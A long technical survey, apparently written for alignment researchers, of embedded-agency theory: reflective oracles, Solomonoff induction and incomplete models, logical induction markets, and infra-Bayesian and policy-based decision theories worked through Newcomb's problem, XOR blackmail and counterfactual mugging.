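| As no evidence about this | 1.5 | 3 |

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the first rule, so its agent cooperates. The second rule, a form of causal decision theory, also applies to the same two universes. Whether the agent cooperates therefore depends on the decision rule as well as on whether its hypotheses include the agent itself.

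The link between the players' behaviour can come from the agent's prior rather than from a special assumption. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so a prior that favours short descriptions makes the agent expect some similarity between itself and others from the start.

To condition on an action, the agent must give it a positive probability. It does so for every action if its hypotheses include a universe in which everything happens at random. If the true universe is also among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge on the truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* obtains such a set of hypotheses from reflective oracles and from a new "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor.

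### Accurate predictions and bad choices

An agent can predict everything that actually happens to it and still choose badly. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents repeatedly play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules or that another player exists. The first agent repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first agent wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Neither agent changes its routine, because its prior gives a very high probability to hypotheses under which any departure leads to zero reward forever.

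Both agents have a grain of truth and learn to predict their own rewards accurately. But the first could win every round by always choosing heads, and the second could win every round by choosing the opposite of the first agent's sequence. Neither agent tests its fear, so its observations never correct that fear. Kalai and Lehrer's players avoid this problem because they know how the game's payoffs work.

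One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the hypothesis's current weight, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, they converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they start without knowing the game. But this guarantee only compares an agent with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that tries a disastrous action and loses all future reward still meets that standard, because no policy could do better from there.

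The agents also have to share an oracle, and many exist. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and a different oracle leads to each outcome. If each driver consults a different one of these two oracles, each wrongly expects the other to follow the same convention, and they crash. Drivers who met repeatedly could learn such a simple rule, but the general guarantee covers only policies that are computable with the agent's own oracle.

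Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that this might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that only predicts itself, because the agent can use one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

### Probability that goes missing

Without a reflective oracle, universal predictors such as AIXI have to include hypotheses that assign the possible next outputs a total probability of less than 1. Their hypotheses are programs, some of which stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. If a program outputs 1 next with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, the remaining 0.2 is the probability that it outputs nothing more.

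Researchers have often interpreted missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument for equating the two. One can also rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a 1 a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. The program then represents a credal set, in which the probability of a 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.5.

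The interpretation can change what an agent should do. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses between two actions in every round. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the hypothesis has a 1/2 probability of stopping its predictions before the reward arrives. The reward in round t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, so always choosing action 1 has a total value of 1.

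If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, because the agent has a 1/2ᵗ chance of receiving the reward in round t. If it means ignorance, an agent that follows the worst-case rule assumes the lowest possible reward in every round that the hypothesis doesn't predict. Rewards in this example are 1 or 2, so the agent assumes 1. The expected reward in round t is then 1 + 1/2ᵗ, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3. The agent should therefore choose action 1 if missing probability means death and action 2 if it means ignorance.

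If the lowest possible reward is 0, as in a common version of AIXI, the two interpretations give the same values. AIXI's standard formula then gives the lower expectation across a credal set, so the agent follows a worst-case rule. Wyeth and Hutter stress that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't itself justify this pessimism, and that one could instead look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities. A reflective oracle replaces the range from 0.3 to 0.5 with one number in it, but another oracle could select a different number, and nothing in the program favours either.

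## Can a forecaster learn from hypotheses that predict only some of the data?

In the sequence whose even bits copy the odd ones, there may be no program that can generate the odd bits. Every computable hypothesis about the whole sequence may then be wrong about those bits. A forecaster built from such hypotheses might still learn the copying rule, but this can depend on how it handles the probability lost when programs stop producing output.

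### Solomonoff induction and the copied bits

Solomonoff induction is the method of prediction behind AIXI. It treats every program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight of a string x is

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The ordinary predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to a 1 following x. Because some programs stop after x, its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The normalised version corrects this by dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x).

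The predictor's error on a bit is 1 minus the probability it gave to the value that occurred. If a k-bit program generates the whole sequence, these errors add up to at most about 0.69k over all time. This guarantee doesn't apply when no program generates the odd bits.

Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence that obeys the copying rule and proved that the ordinary predictor's probability for the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1 on it. The construction builds a string one bit at a time. If one possible next bit has more than a certain small weight, the string continues with the other bit. It stops when neither has more than that weight. A short program can carry out this procedure, so the finished string has a high weight, and the predictor gives most of its probability to the output ending there. To get the sequence, they joined many such strings and wrote every bit twice.

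The predictor doesn't come to expect the wrong bit. When it predicts badly, it might give the correct bit a probability of 0.49 and the wrong bit 0.01, leaving 0.5 assigned to neither. Normalising rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, which raises the correct bit's probability to 0.98. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns the copying rule, and any other computable rule that predicts some of the bits and is always right about them.

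Their proof relied on an unpublished theorem they knew from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, so they proved the convergence another way and measured its speed. For the copied bits, the normalised predictor's errors can add up to infinity, but the sum of their squares is always finite. Errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave like this.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate the slow learning with a forecaster who sees the sun rise every day and also reads a daily bit from a black box. For some sequences of black-box bits, the forecaster's probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow approaches 0, but so slowly that the product of its sunrise probabilities for all future days is still 0. In that sense, it always expects that the sun will eventually fail to rise. No program can generate such a sequence, and the set of these sequences has probability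 0 under every computable probability distribution.

Their upper bounds are also weak for complicated patterns. If a k-bit program checks the pattern, the bound on the sum of squared errors grows roughly as k⁴ × 4^k. They don't know whether a much smaller bound is possible in general. For classification, where the predictor must learn labels for arbitrary inputs, they proved a bound that grows only slightly faster than k³ if the program computing the labels runs within a fixed time limit.

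A predictor can do better still if it takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. For a classifier that always outputs 0, this predictor's total error stays below a constant, while the normalised predictor's can grow without limit. But someone must decide in advance which bits need predicting.

### A market of gamblers

Kosoy used incomplete models, which are convex sets of distributions, as hypotheses. The forecaster starts with a countable list of them. Several models on the list can be true of the same environment, unlike complete hypotheses. If one describes the even bits and another describes every hundredth bit, the forecaster can learn both.

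The forecaster learns by setting prices in an imaginary betting market. At each step it announces a single distribution over the rest of the sequence, and gamblers bet against it at the odds this distribution implies. Suppose the forecast gives "bit 14 equals bit 13" a probability of 0.8. A gambler can pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bits match. This bet gains 20 cents under every distribution in the copying model. The gambler doesn't bet on bit 13, because the model allows any probability for that bit.

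This works for other incomplete models because, whenever a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some bet is fair according to the forecast but profitable on average under every distribution in the set. One of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations, each with a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This describes a noisy sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time, whatever process it measures. A gambler for this model bets on an observation whenever the forecast gives it a probability below 0.1.

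The forecaster chooses a distribution at which the gamblers, as a group, make no profit, whatever happens next. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists if each bet changes continuously with the forecast. Each gambler has a limited budget, so no gambler can make an unlimited profit at the others' expense. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model by some fixed amount, that model's gamblers would make an unlimited profit, so the forecasts must converge to every true model on the list.

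Kosoy proved that this happens with probability 1 whichever distribution in the model is true, even if the environment chooses the odd bits in response to the forecasts. But the guarantee covers a shorter stretch of the future than the one Blackwell and Dubins proved for Bayesian agents. The forecaster becomes confident that the next pair of bits will match, or the pair a thousand places ahead, but not necessarily that all later pairs will. The theorem also gives no convergence rate for the forecasts.

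### Logical induction

Kosoy adapted the market from the theory of uncertainty about mathematics in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). In that theory, a reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

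A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It can ignore most sentences and bet only where it detects a mispricing. Suppose someone has proved "A or B", while A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents. A trader that buys ten shares of each spends $5 on a portfolio that will be worth at least $10. It does not have to predict which sentence is true, and it profits on paper even if nobody can ever prove or refute either one.

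Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited amount before the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents on every share afterwards.

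A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can satisfy this criterion and that the criterion implies many other properties. If an efficient program lists only provable sentences, the inductor learns to give each a price near $1 on the day it appears on the list, perhaps long before anyone could prove it. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, the inductor learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

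In the limit, the prices form a single probability distribution over complete, consistent assignments of true and false. Like Kosoy's gamblers, the traders specify much less than this distribution does. But the inductor doesn't choose actions, and it is impractical because it uses computing time inefficiently and may take extremely long to acquire these properties.

### A sentence about its own price

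A market can include a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy a share of the sentence below 50 cents, when it is worth $1, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is worthless. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price.

Logical induction requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must do neither at some price in between. In effect, a trader's orders can depend on the price only to a limited precision.

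If a new sentence of this kind appears every day, the inductor's price for each day's sentence converges to 50 cents, but it has to fall on both sides of that threshold in a way that traders can't anticipate. If the price always ended up just below 50 cents, every sentence would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares for about 50 cents that turned out to be worth $1. If it always ended up at or just above 50 cents, every sentence would be false, and a trader could profit by selling.

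Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* with a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, your probability for this very claim will be below 80%. Your best response is to give a probability so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below, and to be about 80% confident that the claim will turn out true.

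The inductor also learns facts about its own prices, but only approximately. It becomes nearly certain that a price is between 40 and 60 cents if the price is well inside that range, but it may remain unsure whether a price extremely close to 50 cents is above or below 50. Christiano and colleagues avoided contradiction with a similar limit on what an agent knows about itself. Each day's sentence is definitely true or false, and the agent doesn't need a set of credences or a truth-value gap.

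This also covers a bit-setter that a reflective oracle can't handle, one that computes the agent's exact probability and sets the bit to 1 only if that probability is below 1/2. If it sets a bit this way every day, the inductor's probability approaches 1/2. But the bit-setter could still win about 50 cents a day by betting against the inductor, because it can use the exact price and the criterion protects the inductor only from traders that can't.

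### Traders as scientific theories

Richard Ngo criticised Bayesianism in 2024 for judging propositions instead of whole models, and in 2026 he proposed that logical induction is a major step towards a formal account of science. Traders resemble scientific theories in ways that Bayesian hypotheses don't. A theory can cover one subject and leave the rest open. The conservation of energy, for example, doesn't determine the half-life of tritium. Theories about different subjects can all be true, and at any time people have yet to consider most possible theories.

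Ngo suggested treating a trader's wealth as something like the degree of truth of its model, since a trader that makes a lot of money probably has a model that is roughly right. He also noted that the comparison fails in some ways. Some traders have no model. For example, a trader might notice that "A or B" is cheaper than A alone or B alone and profit from the difference, with no opinion on how likely A and B are. Traders also earn nothing by explaining old evidence, although scientists give a new theory some credit for it. And traders compete for wealth, while theories don't compete for truth in the same way. If a trader with $100 divided its money among ten slightly different versions of itself, each would have only $10 but might be as close to the truth as the original.

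One critic objected that traders' wealth in logical induction is arbitrary from the start. The standard construction limits how much each trader can lose, but it works with any computable list of traders and many ways of dividing the budget among them. The inductor also keeps running traders that have done badly. A trader's budget therefore needn't reflect how much anyone should trust the trader. The critic preferred a related design that holds auctions for decisions and stops running hypotheses that have gone broke.

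This objection counts against reading the budgets as degrees of truth. It doesn't affect the guarantee that no efficient trader can exploit the market, which holds however one sets the budgets. A Bayesian prior is also partly arbitrary, but Bayes' rule gives a definite meaning to changes in a hypothesis's weight, and Ngo's proposal lacks an equivalent rule for wealth.

### A precise forecaster for incomplete models

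Kusum showed in 2026 that a Bayesian forecaster can learn incomplete models without a market, even though all its hypotheses are complete. These hypotheses are the distributions that programs can generate with a reflective oracle. The forecaster averages them, giving more weight to those with short descriptions, and its forecasts are also computable with the oracle.

Kusum's incomplete models set bounds on the probability of a 1 after each history. Kusum combines such a model with the forecaster to build a complete "comparison hypothesis", which uses the forecaster's probability if it is within the bounds and the nearest bound otherwise.

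| Next bit | Bounds on the probability of a 1 | Forecaster | Comparison hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 13 of the copied sequence | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bit 14, after bit 13 was a 1 | exactly 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A bit under some other model | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A program with the oracle can compute the forecaster's probabilities, so it can also generate the comparison hypothesis. The forecaster's average therefore includes that hypothesis, even though its definition refers to the forecaster. As with any Bayesian mixture, the forecaster's total surprise exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits.

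In the copied-bits example, the forecaster and the comparison hypothesis give the same probabilities to the odd bits, so their surprise at those bits is equal. The comparison hypothesis has zero surprise at the even bits, so all of the forecaster's excess surprise comes from them. If w is 1/1024, the forecaster's surprise at the even bits adds up to at most 10 bits over all time, and its errors on them add up to at most about 6.9. These bounds hold whatever the odd bits are, even if no program with the oracle could generate them.

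Ordinary Solomonoff induction can't use this argument. The comparison hypothesis would depend on the predictor's own probabilities. No program can compute these to a known accuracy, so the comparison hypothesis need not be one of the predictor's hypotheses. This helps explain why the normalised predictor's total error on the copied bits can be infinite, while that of Kusum's forecaster must be finite.

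The general theorem has two conditions. A program must be able to compute both bounds at every history, and the true distribution must stay within them. Let dₜ be the distance between the forecast for bit t and the interval that the model allows, with dₜ equal to 0 if the forecast is inside. Then

2 × expected value of (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. It follows that dₜ approaches 0 with probability 1. If K + C is 10, the forecaster should miss the interval by more than 0.1 on at most about 347 occasions in total.

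Kusum's theorem requires only that the environment satisfy the incomplete model, and a single forecaster learns every such model that the environment satisfies. The theorem doesn't assume realizability, so the true distribution need not be among the forecaster's hypotheses. The true distribution also need not be computable, even with the oracle.

The theorem also covers rules that give probabilities, such as "each even bit copies the one before it 90% of the time". Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalised Solomonoff induction could learn such rules. Kusum answers this for the forecaster with an oracle, but not for normalised Solomonoff induction. An extension covers bounds on events that involve a fixed number of future bits. Kosoy's theorem allows a wider range of observations and models, but has no comparable bound on the total error.

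A forecaster can therefore use hypotheses that leave questions open and still make a complete forecast. Kosoy's market already did this by producing a single distribution from sets of distributions. Kusum shows that the learning method can also be Bayesian, with ordinary weights and complete hypotheses. The incomplete model doesn't need its own weight, because the comparison hypothesis represents it in the average.

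The forecaster still needs a probability for each odd bit, and the incomplete model doesn't supply one. Kusum proved that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. If the forecaster gives probabilities close to 0.7 infinitely often, about 70% of those bits are 1s in the long run. Once it has learned the copying rule, its forecasts for even bits are all close to 0 or 1, so nearly all of its forecasts near 0.7 are for odd bits. But calibration is a property of long series of forecasts, so it doesn't determine whether the probability for bit 13 should be 0.35 or 0.5. That may depend on the prior and the choice of oracle.

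## Which agents choose well when someone has predicted them?

Unlike Kusum's forecaster, an agent has to choose as well as predict, and someone may have predicted its choice and arranged its options accordingly. Decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do in that case, even if it knows exactly how the prediction affects its options.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box, A, contains $1,000, and an opaque box, B, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in B if it expected one-boxing, or left B empty if it expected two-boxing.

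*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains a simple argument for each choice. The predictor most likely foresaw the agent's choice, so B is probably empty if the agent takes both boxes and full if it takes only B, which favors taking only B. But the money is already in place, so taking A as well adds $1,000 whatever B contains.

According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the usual calculation of expected utility works only if its states are independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice can't change the contents of box B but is evidence about what the predictor did, so the contents are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice.

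Evidential decision theory uses probabilities conditional on the act:

V(a) = sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends one-boxing.

Causal decision theory uses states that the act can't affect, and keeps their probabilities the same for every act:

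V(a) = sum of P(s) × U(a, s) over all such states s

If p is the probability that B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of p, so the theory recommends two-boxing.

Two-boxers predictably end up with less money. Joyce argued in 1999 that this is because the predictor rewards irrationality. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) summarises his argument using a case in which a lesion makes people likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking would be irrational to give it up, because quitting can't remove the lesion. On Joyce's view, one-boxing is likewise irrational because it can't put money in the box. Functional decision theory recommends both smoking and one-boxing. It treats the cases differently because the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent makes decisions, but the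 lesion doesn't.

Functional decision theory and the closely related updateless decision theory are policy-based. They evaluate a whole policy π from the agent's standpoint before it observes anything, and assume that any predictor responds to that same policy:

V(π) = sum of P(h | π) × U(h) over all histories h

Counterfactual mugging separates this approach from the other two. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy pointed out that agents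 who follow these theories would commit in advance to paying if they could, but they need some outside device to do so.

Policy-based theories also have counterexamples. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes one in which the last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The person can see a live bomb in the left box, while the right box is safe but costs $100. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that the person would take the right box on seeing a bomb, and its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box because people with that policy almost never see a bomb and so almost always save $100, but this person would die by taking it.

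### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to argue that Bayesian agents do badly against predictors. There are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability 1/2. Omega, the predictor, knows both answers and can predict how the agent would bet on each question. Omega asks one of the questions, and the agent can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1.

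Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bets are unrelated to which question Omega asks. He values a bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so he accepts. But whenever there is a question that Bob will get wrong, Omega asks him one. If Bob would bet "yes" on both questions, the results are as follows.

| Answers to A and B | Question Omega asks | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | A | +$1.10 |
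| yes, no | B | −$1 |
| no, yes | A | −$1 |
| no, no | A | −$1 |

The four rows are equally likely, so Bob's average payoff is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475. Any other pair of bets has the same average. Bob can't avoid this loss by choosing a different fixed distribution over the answers and Omega's question. Whatever probability he gives to "yes" once he hears the question, one side of the bet has probability at least 1/2, so he always expects to gain at least 5 cents by taking that side.

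Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that gives the answers the same probabilities but leaves open how Omega chooses the question. For every pair of bets, the set includes a distribution under which she loses $0.475 on average. Declining is worth $0 under every distribution, so she should decline under the worst-case rule.

Bob's mistake is assuming that the question doesn't depend on his bets, although the example is meant to show a weakness of Bayesianism. A Bayesian who knows what Omega does can use a complete hypothesis for each policy, in which the question depends on how he would bet. All four pairs of bets are then worth −$0.475, so he also declines to bet. The post describes dropping Bob's assumption as adopting an odd causal structure. This structure seems less odd for someone who knows that Omega can predict him, since his bets need only affect which question he hears, not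 the answers.

Ingrid doesn't need to know about the prediction to choose well. But if this credal set is her only hypothesis, she also declines to bet when Omega picks the question at random, even though either bet would then gain 5 cents on average.

An agent can do better than refusing if it has a fair coin whose outcome Omega can't foresee. If it tosses the coin to choose between "yes" and "no", it is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and it gains 5 cents on average. This holds under every distribution in Ingrid's set, so she would accept the bet as well.

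*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses a similar game. An agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes, and a predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't open. If the agent and its simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to choose a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average. If they can't, the best policy is to open neither. In another example, a man will die if he travels to the city where Death expects him. He has a chance of escaping if he uses a fair coin that Death can't predict, and *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) shows that evidential decision theory recommends using it.

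An agent may not have such a coin, or Omega may be able to read it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) expresses unease about relying on one, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the decisions an agent will face. Nozick excluded coins from his problem by stipulating that the predictor leaves box B empty if the agent randomises. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) compares this stipulation to a rule that withholds the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

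### Deleting the cases where Omega is wrong

Ingrid's credal set leaves Omega's method open, but it doesn't represent Omega's accuracy, which is essential in Newcomb's problem. If an agent leaves the contents of B open and applies the worst-case rule, it assumes that B is empty and takes both boxes. Kosoy told Filan that "Omega will predict what I do" isn't a legitimate hypothesis in standard reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Hypotheses there give probabilities for the next observation after each sequence of actions and observations, and can't refer to what the agent would do in other circumstances.

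Gelb's 2025 post on Newcomb-like problems describes a model that can represent accurate prediction. Its states contain a predicted policy and the observations so far. At the start of each round, every policy is a possible prediction, and the model assigns no weights among them. The agent then acts. If its action matches the predicted policy, the rules of the problem determine the probabilities of the next observation. If it doesn't, the history is contradictory, and the model deletes its probability.

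The figures below are Gelb's losses, which run from 0 to 1, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. Deleted probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0. If π is the agent's policy and π′ is the predicted one, then

Loss(π) = highest value, over all π′, of the sum of P(h | π′) × L(h)

where the sum includes only histories h in which π and π′ never disagree.

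In Newcomb's problem, Gelb sets the loss at 0 if the agent gets $1,000,000 and 1 if it gets $1,000.

| Agent's policy | Loss if Omega predicted one box | Loss if Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0 | 0 (deleted) | 0 |
| Two boxes | 0 (deleted) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. It has not ruled out a mistaken prediction, but a mistake can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as though Omega will be right.

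In an earlier version of this idea, a mistaken prediction sent the agent to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that this began as an ad hoc device. Allowing hypotheses to contain contradictions made Nirvana unnecessary, because a contradiction leaves an empty set of possibilities, and the worst case over an empty set is automatically infinitely good.

A case called XOR blackmail uses the model more fully. There is a 1% chance that an agent's house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the agent will pay. He drafts a letter in which he asks for $1,000 and states that either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't. He sends the letter only if this statement is true.

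Evidential decision theory recommends paying because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites. But an agent with a policy of paying gets the letter whenever its house has no termites, which is 99% of the time, while an agent with a policy of refusing gets it only when there are termites. Neither policy affects whether there are termites. In the results below, a $1,000,000 loss counts as 1 and a $1,000 loss as 0.001.

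| Agent's policy | Loss if the blackmailer predicted payment | Loss if the blackmailer predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the blackmailer predicted that the agent would refuse, but the agent would actually pay, the letter arrives only if there are termites, which has a 1% chance. Paying then contradicts the prediction, so the model deletes that 1% of the probability. In the other 99% there is no letter and no loss. The agent's worst case is therefore a correct prediction, so the agent refuses. On average, a policy of paying costs $10,990 and a policy of refusing costs $10,000.

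Causal decision theory also recommends refusing, since paying can't remove termites. In counterfactual mugging, both older theories recommend keeping the $100. But Gelb's model gives a worst-case loss of 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays.

### When the agent can see into the box

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Omega fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing it full. The best policies take only B if it is full, and they earn $1,000,000. Gelb's model doesn't single them out. It assigns a loss of 0 to $1,000,000, 0.999 to $1,000 and 1 to $0.

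| Boxes taken if B is empty | Boxes taken if B is full | Loss when Omega predicts correctly | Worst case in Gelb's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 0 | 1 |
| one | two | 1 | 1 |
| two | one | 0 | 0.999 |
| two | two | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The last two policies tie in the model, although one earns $1,000,000 and the other $1,000. Suppose the agent would take both boxes if B is empty and only one if B is full, but Omega wrongly predicts that it would take both in either case. Omega therefore leaves B empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. Omega was wrong only about what the agent would do if B were full, and the agent never sees a full box. No action contradicts the prediction, so the model deletes nothing.

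The model succeeds if Omega's decision instead depends on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Suppose Omega leaves B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would then take both. An agent that would take only B in that situation can be sure it will never face it, because its action would contradict the prediction. As Appel and Kosoy describe in *belief functions and decision theory*, their approach works when the agent must make a bad situation worse to prevent it, but has trouble when the agent must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible. In the second case, a false prediction can keep the agent from ever reaching the good situation.

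These cases differ in whether they are pseudocausal. A problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories all agree with π* is also a best policy. In other words, any policy that differs from π* only in situations that never arise under that policy is just as good. The transparent problem with a full-box prediction is not pseudocausal, because an agent that always takes two boxes only ever sees an empty B, and it then does exactly what the best policy in the third row of the table would do. Newcomb's original problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal.

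Gelb proved that when an agent repeatedly faces a pseudocausal problem, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest possible loss in the real problem as the agent gives more weight to later rounds. A policy that is nearly optimal in the model is then also nearly optimal in the real problem.

A small error rate makes the full-box problem pseudocausal. Suppose that when Omega predicts that the agent would take two boxes on seeing a full B, it still fills B 1% of the time. The agent will eventually see a full box, and if it takes only one, it contradicts any prediction that it would take two. In a single round this makes no difference, because the model deletes only 1% of the probability, but a long series of false predictions leaves hardly any. The table compares two policies that both take two boxes if B is empty, using a slightly different scale on which $1,001,000 is a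 loss of 0 and $1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001.

| Rounds | Worst average loss, one box if B is full | Worst average loss, two boxes if B is full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

With infinite reward for a contradiction, even a 1% chance of one would settle the matter in the first round.

If Omega makes no errors, the agent can add the noise itself by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intended. Kosoy told Filan that this works, apart from a small penalty for the noise, and that learning agents often need to act at random anyway to explore. But Kosoy called the method "a little hacky" and knew of no deep philosophical justification for it.

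Kosoy has since leaned towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal. Every decision theory fails on some problems, since Omega could punish anyone who follows it, so a fair comparison has to exclude some cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the policy-based theories, proposed that a problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Kosoy would also require pseudocausality, because an agent must be able to reject a hypothesis when it sees something ruled out by that hypothesis. For example, an agent that concludes box B will be empty and then sees that it is full has reason to doubt its whole account of the game. One critic replied that a good learning agent should be able to learn to solve non-pseudocausal problems despite this difficulty, but Kosoy suspects this is provably impossible.

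### Which change deserves the credit?

Gelb's model leaves the prediction open and also evaluates whole policies, so critics have asked why a Bayesian who chose whole policies wouldn't do just as well. Such an agent would need a complete hypothesis for each policy, giving the probability of every history when Omega predicts that policy. Each problem's statement already gives these probabilities.

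| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Bayesian who chooses policies | Gelb's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
| Transparent boxes, B is full, no errors | two boxes | undefined | one box | either |
| Transparent boxes, B is full, rare errors, many rounds | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |

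(The evidential value is undefined in the fourth row because an agent that sees a full box and takes both has a probability of zero.)

The Bayesian who chooses policies matches Gelb's model in four rows and does better in the other. Appel and Kosoy proved a general version of this result. If there is a single environment that responds to the agent's policy, their theory can reproduce the choices of updateless decision theory exactly. Their proof allows a broader class of hypotheses, which also covers transparent boxes without errors. They called their analysis of these problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent starts with the right hypothesis.

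A related complaint is that the model's results are already contained in its designer's assumptions. One critic asked why anyone should give mistaken predictions an infinite reward and then ignore them, rather than just remove them. In Newcomb's problem, the result is the same as for an evidential agent who gives mistaken predictions zero probability. Kosoy's later version does remove them, but the designer still has to specify which actions contradict which predictions.

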